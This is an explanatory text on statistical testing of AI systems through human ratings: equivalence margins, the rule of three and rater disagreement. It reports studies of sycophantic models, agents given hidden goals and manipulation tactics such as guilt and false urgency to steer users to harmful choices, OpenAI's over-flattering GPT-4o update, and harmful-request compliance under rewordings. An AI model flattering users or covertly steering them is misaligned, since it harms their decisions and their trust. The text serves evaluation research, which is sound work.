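Raters should guess the source only after they have finished scoring, because asking earlier would encourage them to look for clues. Researchers can then check whether the difference between the systems is similar for raters who guessed correctly and those who guessed wrongly. Accuracy near 50% is reassuring only if the confidence interval is narrow. With 50 correct guesses out of 100 independent pairs, the 95% interval runs from about 40% to 60%, so raters might still have a modest ability to recognise the source.

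Researchers can also make the source harder to guess by giving both systems' responses the same format and length, but this changes the comparison. If users will see the new system's long bulleted answers, a study of shortened, reformatted versions does not measure how they would rate the originals.

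## Ratings of aligned and unaligned behaviour

If people give similar blinded ratings to an aligned and an unaligned version of a model, the developer may conclude that alignment training has not reduced quality, which is a claim of non-inferiority. A critic may conclude from the same ratings that people cannot see misalignment. This is a claim of equivalence in perception, meaning that people tell the versions apart little better than they would by guessing.

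If people cannot see misalignment, their ratings leave out part of what makes a response good or bad, so equal ratings are poor evidence that the aligned and unaligned versions are equally good. If people can see it and still rate the versions equally, the critic is wrong to say they cannot, and something else about the unaligned version must have made up for the misalignment.

The critic's claim also needs a separate test. Suppose the company from the worked example trains its system to flatter users less, and the new version passes a non-inferiority test on rated quality. To learn whether people notice the flattery, the company could show them both versions' responses to a prompt and ask which one flatters the user more. If people were only guessing, the company would need about 214 independent judgements for an 80% chance of showing that their accuracy is within 10 percentage points of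 50%.

### Whether alignment training lowers quality

The most direct test of the developer's claim is to have people rate the same model before and after alignment training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) used a related design at OpenAI, comparing two kinds of safety training on otherwise matched models. Refusal training teaches a model to answer fully or refuse, depending on what the user seems to intend. Safe-completion training instead scores the answer, multiplying a helpfulness score by a safety score, both between 0 and 1, so a dangerous answer scores zero and a harmless but useless one scores low.

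Automated graders and human reviewers, who compared anonymised answers side by side, found the safe-completion answers more helpful. Both models had gone through safety training, so the result suggests that one method reduces helpfulness less than the other. Measuring how much either method reduces helpfulness compared with no safety training would require a third version of the model. Yuan and colleagues also report comparable safety on openly malicious requests, which is a non-inferiority claim that needs its own margin.

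The result can also depend on how quality is defined. In their automated evaluation, Yuan and colleagues averaged helpfulness only over answers that the grader had judged safe. This keeps a model from earning credit for dangerous help, but it does not measure what users gain or lose overall. For example, a model might answer 50 of 100 borderline requests in full, scoring 4 out of 4 for helpfulness on each, and refuse the other 50, scoring 1 on each. If 30 of the full answers are unsafe, the average over all answers is 2.5, but the average over the 70 safe ones is 1.9.

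Alignment can lower users' approval of a model when it reduces flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o. The sycophantic (excessively agreeable and flattering) version treated the person's actions as justified, and the other treated them as unjustified. People who talked to the sycophantic version became 1.03 points more convinced, on a 7-point scale, that they had been in the right, and 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship.

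Participants also rated the more flattering version's responses 0.46 points higher for quality (95% interval 0.27 to 0.66). The company's margin of 0.25 on a 5-point scale is equivalent to about 0.38 on a 7-point scale, and the interval extends well past that. The less flattering version therefore had significantly lower quality ratings, and Cheng and colleagues' data do not show that it was non-inferior. A developer who required non-inferiority in user ratings would have rejected it, even though it left people more willing to apologise.

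The less flattering version may have deserved part of its lower rating. The researchers had instructed it to treat people's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", which is harsher than most advisers would be, and nobody had established who was at fault in these conflicts. A second experiment avoided this problem by using four written dilemmas in which readers of an online forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Each of the 804 participants read one response, which either agreed with the forum or sided with the writer. Participants rated the responses that sided with the writer 0.64 points higher (0.30 to 0.97).

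### Manipulative agents that most people found helpful

The critic's claim that people cannot see misalignment often rests on studies in which users rate an AI system well even though it works against them. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 233 people. Half faced decisions about money, such as which fitness tracker to buy, and half faced emotional ones, such as how to handle criticism at work. For each decision, the researchers designed one option to be best and three to be harmful.

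Participants rated the options, talked to one of three AI agents for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. The agents all ran on GPT-4o with different instructions. A neutral agent served the user's interests. A manipulative agent had a hidden goal, with 100 points for steering the user to a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the best one. A third agent had the same goal and a list of psychological tactics, such as guilt and false urgency.

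Both manipulative agents changed people's choices. For money decisions, people moved to a harmful option in 28.3% of cases with the neutral agent, 61.4% with the hidden-goal agent and 59.6% with the agent that also had tactics. For emotional decisions, the figures were 12.8%, 42.3% and 41.5%. These comparisons treat each person's three decisions as independent, but the effects were also large in a model that accounted for the repetition.

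The abstract gives higher rates for money decisions than the main text does, 35.8% for the neutral agent and 62.3% for the hidden-goal agent. The detailed results support the main text, because they divide all decisions into four categories and the percentages add up to 100% only with the lower figures.

Afterwards, participants answered an open question about whether the agent had been helpful, and the researchers coded each answer as yes or no. Sabour and colleagues call the rates for the manipulative agents "comparable" to those for the neutral one, and infer that people were largely unaware of the manipulation. The published group sizes make it possible to calculate intervals for the differences:

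| Decisions | Manipulative agent | Neutral agent helpful | Manipulative agent helpful | Difference, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Hidden goal | 39 of 40 (97.5%) | 33 of 38 (86.8%) | 10.7 | −2 to +25 |
| Money | Hidden goal and tactics | 39 of 40 (97.5%) | 30 of 38 (78.9%) | 18.6 | +4 to +34 |
| Emotional | Hidden goal | 34 of 39 (87.2%) | 32 of 37 (86.5%) | 0.7 | −15 to +17 |
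| Emotional | Hidden goal and tactics | 34 of 39 (87.2%) | 31 of 41 (75.6%) | 11.6 | −6 to +28 |

For financial decisions, the interval for the agent with tactics excludes zero. The difference is also significant in the paper's supplementary test (p = 0.03 after correction for multiple comparisons), so "comparable" is wrong for this pair. The other three differences are not significant, but their intervals are too wide to support equivalence. Even for the closest pair, the data are compatible with the manipulative agent losing the approval of one person in six.

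The trial was too small to show that the agents were equally helpful. Sabour and colleagues based their sample size on 246 decisions in each domain, three per participant. But each participant gave only one answer about helpfulness, which left about 40 answers per agent in each domain. With groups of that size and a rate near 87%, the smallest detectable difference is about 21 percentage points.

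Participants also rated how personalised, sound and informative the agent's help was on 10-point scales, and none of these ratings differed significantly between agents. The differences had standard errors of about 0.5 points, so their 90% confidence intervals were about 1.6 points wide, too wide to fit within an equivalence margin of ±0.5 points.

People can also call an agent helpful while being aware of its motives. The researchers searched the answers to another open question for remarks that the agent seemed to be influencing the user. For money decisions, no one made such a remark about the neutral agent, but 5 of 38 people did about the hidden-goal agent and 11 of 38 did about the agent with tactics. Since 30 of the 38 people who used the agent with tactics called it helpful, at least three of them must have noticed the influence and still called the agent helpful.

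For emotional decisions, the figures were 1 of 39, 3 of 37 and 4 of 41, and the differences were not significant (p = 0.41). Sabour and colleagues suggest that the manipulation was better hidden there. It may have been, but compared with the neutral agent, the interval for the agent with tactics runs from 5 percentage points fewer such remarks to 20 more. The question did not mention influence, so the counts leave out anyone who was suspicious but did not say so.

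The trial gives good evidence that most people can approve of an agent that is steering them towards a worse choice. This finding is serious and does not depend on a null result. Some of the data conflict with the stronger claim that people approved of the manipulative agents as much as the neutral one, and the rest are not enough to establish it.

### One model with four sets of instructions

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) used four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The accurate version, which they call "objective", had to judge claims on their merits and hold its position unless the user offered a good reason to change it. The default version had no special instructions. The mildly flattering version led with agreement and raised doubts gently, and the strongly flattering version never contradicted the user.

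The four versions all scored between 53% and 54% on a test of general knowledge, but they differed greatly when a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer. The accurate version finished with 81.9% of its answers correct, the default with 59.6%, the mildly flattering version with 44.7% and the strongly flattering one with 8.7%.

Naveed and Fain then randomly assigned 200 people to one version each. Every participant discussed three policy questions with it, such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics, and rated each conversation on 5-point scales. The accurate version did worse than the others. Here are the published differences, compared with the margin of 0.25 points that the company has used throughout:

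| Rating | Accurate version compared with | Difference | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect | Default | −0.78 | −1.03 to −0.53 | Lower by more than the margin |
| Respect | Mildly flattering | −0.71 | −0.97 to −0.44 | Lower by more than the margin |
| Respect | Strongly flattering | −0.81 | −1.06 to −0.56 | Lower by more than the margin |
| Satisfaction | Default | −0.64 | −0.90 to −0.39 | Lower by more than the margin |
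| Satisfaction | Mildly flattering | −0.47 | −0.76 to −0.18 | Lower, but perhaps by less than the margin |
| Satisfaction | Strongly flattering | −0.52 | −0.81 to −0.22 | Lower, but perhaps by less than the margin |
| Trust | Default | −0.52 | −0.78 to −0.25 | Lower by just more than the margin |

If the accurate version stands for the aligned one, the developer's claim fails clearly when users' approval is the measure of quality.

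Ratings of the default and the strongly flattering version did not differ significantly. The paper gives no interval for this comparison, but by subtraction, the strongly flattering version scored 0.03 points higher for respect and 0.12 points lower for satisfaction. If ratings varied about equally in all the groups, the standard errors of these differences would be about 0.13 and 0.14. The 90% intervals would then be about −0.18 to +0.24 for respect, which just fits inside the margin, and about −0.35 to +0.11 for satisfaction, which does not. So the two versions were probably equivalent in respect, but the study does not establish equivalence in satisfaction.

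The researchers measured the 8.7% accuracy on factual questions, but the participants discussed opinions, where the model had few facts to get wrong. They may never have seen the low accuracy, which was the largest difference between the two versions, so the study doesn't show that people failed to notice it.

The low ratings of the accurate version show that the rating form could detect a difference in manner, but not that it could detect a difference in accuracy (the problem of assay sensitivity). The scale may also have left too little room at the top, since the strongly flattering version averaged 4.47 out of 5 for respect. The default version was itself quite flattering. On one test of agreement with users' stated views, it agreed 71.7% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the accurate version and 89.5% for the strongly flattering one.

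A separate group of 198 people wrote two emails and revised them using feedback from one of the four versions. The quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between versions (p = 0.96). Another language model, GPT-5.6-Sol, graded each draft from 0 to 5 without being told which version had given the feedback, so these scores are not evidence about what human readers would notice.

The results illustrate how much the margin matters. The 95% intervals for the other three versions' differences from the default all lie between −0.13 and +0.21, so a margin of 0.25 would make them equivalent to it. But the emails improved by only 0.30 points on average between the first draft and the last, so a version could lose most of that improvement and still pass. A margin of half the default version's gain, following the method that US drug regulators use, would be 0.14. The strongly flattering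 version's interval runs from −0.11 to +0.19, so with that margin it is non-inferior to the default but not equivalent. There was also no group that revised its emails alone, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the feedback.

### What people see when the question is direct

Most of these studies inferred what people noticed from ratings of something else, or from what they happened to mention. Cheng and colleagues, for example, asked participants to write down their impressions after the conversations, then used GPT-4o to count how many described the AI as objective or unbiased. For the flattering version 7% did, and for the other 8%, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.18).

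If all 1,604 participants in the two experiments wrote such a reflection, the 95% interval for the difference would extend about 2.6 percentage points in either direction. So people probably volunteered the word "objective", or something like it, about equally often for both versions. This is worrying because some people evidently mistook flattery for an impartial opinion. But more than nine in ten people did not mention objectivity, and Cheng and colleagues note that some of them may have had a view without writing it down. The same participants also rated the versions' quality and trustworthiness differently, so the result does not mean that the versions seemed alike.

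Raters can do much better when the rating form specifies the fault to look for. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how bad examples in a prompt can make a model misbehave on unrelated questions. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless advice about finance or extreme sports, presented either as the assistant's earlier answers or as documents to consult. Two annotators then read 320 of the model's answers, 80 from each combination of topic and presentation, and judged whether each was misaligned. The annotators saw only the question and the answer.

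The annotators agreed on 98.4% of the answers, disagreeing on only five. Because most of the answers were harmless, two people who each marked the same share of answers at random would have agreed about 75% of the time. The kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, was 0.94.

The annotators' labels also differed between conditions, which matters because annotators can agree and still be wrong. After a third person settled disagreements, 31.3% of the finance answers were labelled misaligned when the bad advice had appeared as the assistant's own, and none were when it had appeared in documents. For sports, the figures were 26.3% and 1.3%. The annotators did not know which condition each answer came from, so their expectations could not have produced this pattern.

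People who were looking for misalignment could thus easily see it in these answers. Liu and colleagues' result does not directly apply to the agents in Sabour and colleagues' trial. An agent that praises one fitness tracker and plays down its subscription fee may never write a sentence that looks misaligned on its own. A reader would have to compare the advice with the user's budget and the other options to recognise the manipulation.

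Recognising a fault and marking a system down for it are also separate steps. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, developed a questionnaire with items such as "Showed excessive flattery". People who read conversations with a chatbot rated flattering chatbots far higher than challenging ones, with scores of 4.09 versus 2.70 out of 5 in one sample of 291 people and 3.94 versus 2.92 in another of 295. If the scores were normally distributed, a randomly chosen reader of a flattering conversation would give a higher score than a randomly chosen reader of a challenging one about 95% of the time in the first sample and 87% in the second.

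Yet these scores were almost unrelated to whether readers would want to use the chatbot. The correlation was −0.01 in both samples, and with about 290 people the 95% interval is only about ±0.12. The correlation with trust was nearly as weak, at −0.08 and −0.11.

The overall correlation was near zero because readers reacted negatively to one of the three traits the questionnaire measured and positively to another. They were less inclined to use a chatbot they saw as too eager to please (correlations of −0.18 and −0.23) and more inclined to use one they saw as enthusiastic (+0.29 and +0.32). The third trait, uncritical agreement, made little difference. Rehani and colleagues' participants were reading other people's conversations, and may have been quicker to spot flattery than someone receiving it.

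### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had the same problem with a product that 500 million people used each week. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that turned out to make the model noticeably more flattering and more likely to encourage users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's pre-release checks. OpenAI had tried the model on a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and how much they used it. The users seemed to like the model, and the automated evaluations generally looked good too. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was "slightly off", but OpenAI had not asked them to check for flattery, and no other pre-release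 test measured it. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The test results favoured the update, so low power was not the problem. A larger sample would only have made OpenAI more certain that users liked it. The update may also have had an advantage on these measures because its training newly included a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this reward, combined with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. When a developer both trains and tests a model on users' approval, a good result partly reflects that training, regardless of how the rest of the model's behaviour changed.

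OpenAI kept user ratings, but said it would test for flattery directly and would block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even if users' ratings looked good. It also wanted more feedback from users, and its earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, promises more ways for people to try a model and comment on it before release.

### What equal approval can establish

Two versions can earn equal approval for opposite reasons. Suppose flattery adds 0.3 points to every rating of the unaligned version, but that version also makes a serious mistake on 30% of prompts, and raters take off a full point each time:

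0.3 − 0.30 × 1.0 = 0

A large enough equivalence test would correctly show that raters approve of the two versions about equally, even though one version is seriously wrong far more often than the other. If raters caught only half of the mistakes, the unaligned version would score 0.15 points higher. More ratings cannot reveal the difference in serious mistakes, because an average doesn't show the individual ratings behind it.

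Users' ratings are still worth collecting, because only users know whether they felt respected or whether a response met their need. Naveed and Fain had told the accurate version to skip unnecessary praise and stop once it had made its point. Its low scores for respect may reflect a curt manner that a developer could correct without making it less accurate. If the developer ignored those scores, people might move to a more pleasant but less reliable assistant.

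Users can also point out faults that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and user feedback helped it recognise the GPT-4o problem within days of release. In the trial by Sabour and colleagues, the agent with tactics lost some approval on money decisions. A clear fall in ratings is therefore worth investigating, although steady ratings are only weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

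Researchers' own labels are also open to dispute. Sabour and colleagues classed as harmful a product that had more features than the user had asked for and cost more than the stated budget, though some buyers might reasonably prefer it. There is no correct answer to whether a four-day week should become standard, so much of what a developer can measure about a conversation on that question is whether people found it fair and useful.

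The practical solution is to measure behaviour as well as approval, which need not require a large sample. If the rates that Sabour and colleagues found for the hidden-goal agent were the true ones, detecting its effect on money decisions, the measure closest to the harm, would take about 32 independent decisions per group for 80% power. Detecting its effect on helpfulness, a less sensitive measure, would take about 96 people per group for the same power.

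The company could test its less flattering system the same way, by giving people decisions with a known best option and counting how many choose it. If it has only the general rating, it can say that users approved of the two versions about equally in conversations of that kind. It cannot conclude from this that the versions behaved alike, or that nobody could have told them apart.

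## Rare harms, divided raters and multiple criteria

Two systems can have the same average rating even though one occasionally gives a dangerous answer, or pleases half its users and annoys the rest. A gain on one criterion can also hide a loss on another. An equivalence test on the average would probably pass in all these cases, so evaluators have to look for such differences separately.

### Harms too rare to move the average

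Suppose the company's new system gives a dangerous answer to 1% of prompts, and raters score each of those answers 1 instead of 5. The average score falls by 0.01 × 4 = 0.04 points. With a standard deviation of 1.0, a study would need about 4,900 prompts to detect that drop with 80% power. Under the company's margin of 0.25, the system could give dangerous answers to 6% of prompts and still count as equivalent.

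Counting the dangerous answers is more informative, even if the count is zero. If each answer is harmful with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n answers are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons reading reports of operations without complications. They state it for n above 30.

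| Answers, none harmful | Upper bound on the rate of harm |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Even under the last bound, a system that gives a million answers a day could give 100 harmful ones. The "3" also depends on the type of interval and the confidence level. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses an exact two-sided interval, which gives about 3.7/n at the 95% level and 5.3/n at the 99% level.

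The rule assumes that raters recognise every harmful answer. If they catch only half, 300 answers without a reported harm are consistent with a true harm rate of up to 2%.

The bound is deliberately pessimistic, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against using it to compare two options. If the old system gave one harmful answer in 1,000 and the new one gave none in 300, comparing the old system's observed rate of 0.1% with the new system's upper bound of 1% would make the new one look ten times worse.

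When harms do occur, a handful of them is weak evidence about which system is safer. In *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?*, Fischer and Läubli (2020) asked ten professional translators at an insurance company to mark errors in three translated documents. Half the segments came from a professional and half from a machine, but the researchers told the translators that everything was machine output. In the German-to-English document, the translators found omissions in 1 of 150 human segments and 5 of 150 machine segments (p = 0.214).

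The difference is 2.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about −0.9 to +6.9. The ratio is even less certain. The six omissions are compatible with the machine omitting content anywhere from about half as often as the human to over 200 times as often. With one omission in the human segments, the difference would have been significant only if the machine segments had at least eight. Detecting a true difference of the observed size would take roughly 430 segments of each kind. Fischer and Läubli say that judging parity would require a larger sample.

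In the other two languages, the human segments had more omissions (14 against 12 in French, and 4 against 1 in Italian). Across all three languages, the omission rate was 3.0% for the human translations and 2.8% for the machine ones, with an interval of about −2.0 to +1.7 points for the difference (machine minus human). These data are therefore still consistent with the machine omitting content one and a half times as often as the human.

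### When test prompts are not independent or realistic

The rule of three can be badly wrong if the prompts resemble one another. Suppose the company's 300 prompts are ten rewordings of each of 30 questions. If all the rewordings of a question succeed or fail together, the study has only 30 independent trials, and the bound is about 10% instead of 1%.

However, a model can respond differently to different rewordings of the same request. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated how often several small language models would comply with harmful requests. One model, Phi-4, had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes. For the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings, the chance was 19%. The true bound for the company's 300 prompts is therefore between 1% and 10%,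 and finding no harmful answers to one wording is weak evidence about the others.

Repeating the same prompt does not solve this problem, because it measures the risk for that prompt alone, but it can reveal risks that a single answer misses. When Angell and colleagues sampled one answer from Llama-3.1-8B to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. After 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests had produced at least one harmful answer. An automated judge labelled the answers.

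The bound also applies only to the settings the researchers tested. In an example from Nazeri and colleagues, a model gave no harmful answers to a prompt at one randomness setting and four at a higher one.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why a test can miss failures that later appear in use. Real prompts may be more likely to cause failures than test prompts, and there are far more of them. Test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of prompts, while widely used models receive billions a day.

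Their method addresses the second reason. It estimates each test prompt's probability of producing the unwanted behaviour, then extrapolates from the ten highest probabilities to a larger number of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source, so it does not help if users ask different kinds of questions.

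Human raters can seldom read 30,000 answers. Angell and colleagues reduce the number by sampling from a version of the model altered to misbehave more often. They then weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. About 500 samples were enough to estimate rates near 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators of commercial systems rarely have.

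### People with opposite preferences

If two systems each win half the votes, raters may have no lasting preference, or half of them may strongly prefer each system. When each rater votes only once, these cases produce the same data, because a randomly chosen rater has a 50% chance of voting either way. More raters cannot separate them, but more votes from each rater can. Suppose everyone votes on ten different pairs, without ties:

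| | No lasting preferences | Half prefer each system |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rater picks the new system | 50% for everyone | 90% for half, 10% for the rest |
| New system's share of all votes | 50% | 50% |
| Raters who pick the same system at least eight times | 11% | 93% |

With weaker preferences of 70% and 30%, the last figure would be 38%, so the company would need more raters or more votes from each to be confident of a split. Allowing ties helps only partly, because although many ties suggest indifference, few ties can mean that raters disagree with one another or that each rater's preference changes from prompt to prompt.

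In drug research, average bioequivalence compares two products' average levels in the body. It usually requires the 90% interval for the ratio of averages to lie between 80% and 125%. *Individual bioequivalence revisited* explains that researchers proposed individual bioequivalence in the early 1990s to ensure that a person could switch products without a change in efficacy or safety. Existing users face a similar switch when the company replaces its old system.

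FDA's *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2001) gives a criterion for individual bioequivalence that adds three quantities:

- the square of the difference between the products' averages
- the variance between people in how much the products differ for them, known as the subject-by-formulation interaction
- the new product's variance within a person minus the old product's

The total is divided by the old product's variance within a person, or by a fixed constant if that variance is small, and the result must stay below a limit. The interaction corresponds to the variance of the raters' leans in the section on power. A new system could also fail because of the third quantity, if its quality were much less consistent for the same user.

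The FDA recommended estimating the interaction by giving each person both products twice. If someone takes each product only once, a lasting difference between their responses to the two products can't be separated from ordinary variation between doses. The second dose of each product shows how large that variation is.

A test of average equivalence can pass even when many individual results fall outside its range, as happened with Levothyrox, a thyroid drug, in France. A new formulation passed a test of average bioequivalence with 204 healthy volunteers, using a strict range of 90% to 111%. After more than two million patients had to switch, 31,411 reported adverse reactions. Concordet, Gandia and colleagues (2019) reanalysed the trial in *Levothyrox® New and Old Formulations* and found that only 32.8% of volunteers had individual ratios within that range after adjustment for the hormone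 their bodies already produced, compared with 83.3% without the adjustment.

The 32.8% does not show that the formulations had lasting differences for most people. If each measurement varied by about 18% around a person's own average, this variation alone would put only about a third of the ratios within the range. The volunteers took each formulation once, so the trial cannot distinguish this variation from lasting differences. Concordet and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities in *Authors' Reply to Lechat et al* (2019). The trial also cannot establish what caused the patients' reactions.

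Regulators did not adopt individual bioequivalence as a routine requirement. FDA's 2022 draft of *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* states that regulators do not currently use the approach, and the final version (2026) replaced the 2001 guidance.

Rating studies can measure the interaction more easily than drug trials can, because one person can judge many prompts. Suppose each rater scores both systems on 20 prompts and no rater has a lasting preference. If the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 1.0 per prompt, the raters' average differences would have a standard deviation of 1.0/√20 = 0.22. About 26% of raters would then appear, by chance, to prefer one system by more than the company's margin of 0.25.

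Now suppose half the raters truly favour one system by 0.5 points and half favour the other by the same amount. The variance of their average differences would be about 0.30. Subtracting the 0.05 expected from chance leaves 0.25, so the standard deviation of their true preferences is 0.5. The overall average would still be zero, and the systems could pass an equivalence test even though every rater's preference was twice the margin. The company might let users choose between the systems instead of replacing one with the other.

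### Several criteria at once

Raters often score outputs on several qualities, such as accuracy, clarity and tone. To claim that two systems are equivalent on all of them, the analyst must show equivalence on each. Each test can use the usual significance level, as with the two halves of TOST, because requiring more tests to pass cannot increase the risk of a false claim.

Requiring every test to pass reduces the study's power. If the systems are identical and each of 24 independent tests has 80% power, the chance that all of them pass is 0.8²⁴, or about 0.5%. An 80% chance of passing all 24 requires about 99% power on each. With the company's margin of 0.25, this raises the number of prompts from 138 to about 290. If the systems differ slightly on even one criterion, the study may need many more prompts.

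An analyst who wants to claim equivalence on any criterion that passes needs to correct for the number tested. If the systems differed by exactly the margin on all 24 independent criteria, testing each at the 5% level would wrongly pass at least one in about 71% of studies. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by 24 and tests each criterion at about 0.2%. Holm's method gives the same protection with more power. It compares the smallest p-value with Bonferroni's threshold, the next smallest with 5%/23, and so on until a test fails.

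Yuan An (2026), in *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research*, applied equivalence tests to 24 criteria for exam questions. GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote about 1,000 maths questions to match the topics and difficulty of questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Both models then scored the original and generated questions from 1 to 5, without being told the source.

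A criterion passed only if the original questions and the two generated sets were all equivalent to one another within a margin of 0.2 standard deviations. Between 9 and 12 criteria passed, depending on the judge and the method of analysis. Eight always passed, including factual accuracy and having a correct answer key, and ten always failed.

The study defined "strict similarity" as passing all 24 criteria and "practical similarity" as passing at least 19. The generated questions met neither standard. The practical standard is hard to defend because a set of questions with wrong answer keys could fail the answer-key criterion and still qualify. A better rule would require the questions to pass every criterion named in advance as essential.

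A failed criterion also does not mean that the generated questions were worse. On four of the ten criteria that always failed, including overall quality and the plausibility of the wrong options, both judges gave both generated sets higher averages than the originals. Both judges scored both generated sets lower on only two: whether a question tested the skill on its label and whether it tested mainly that skill.

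In one failure, the Gemini judge scored the original questions much lower for unsupported content (4.18, against 4.90 and 4.88 for the generated sets). The study attributes this to software losing graphs and tables when it extracted the originals from PDF files, which has little to do with the questions' quality.

None of this shows in the overall averages. The Gemini judge gave the original questions an average of 4.80 and those by GPT-5-nano 4.82, but it scored the generated questions 0.70 points better on unsupported content and 0.26 points worse on testing the labelled skill.

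Because the judges were models, the study does not show what teachers or students would notice. The models scored their own questions as well as each other's, using criteria that an AI system had helped to write. According to the study, the two judges may share blind spots, so their agreement does not replace human ratings.

### A row of non-significant results

As the pooled heart-attack trials showed, several non-significant results can together reveal a difference. The same can happen with ten criteria on one rating form. Suppose the company's 100 prompts give a difference of −0.10 on every criterion, each with a standard error of 0.10 and p = 0.32. What the ten results show together depends on how closely their errors are related:

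| Correlation between errors | Standard error of the average | p-value for the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.032 | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 0.074 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.32 |

If the errors are independent, the ten results are strong evidence that the new system is worse. If the errors are perfectly correlated, for example because raters form one overall impression and score every criterion to match it, the ten results contain no more information than one. The results are not evidence of equality in either case.

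Fischer and Läubli's translation study compared machine and human translations on three types of error in three languages and found no significant difference in any of the nine comparisons. The direction of the difference in omissions varied by language, but the machine translations had more segments with wrong terminology in all three languages (15 against 8 in English, 39 against 27 in French and 19 against 18 in Italian). When the languages are pooled, 11.5% of machine segments and 8.4% of human segments had wrong terminology, a difference of 3.1 percentage points with a 95% interval of about −0.2 to +6.4. This difference is still not significant (p = 0.07), but it points towards worse terminology in the machine translations.
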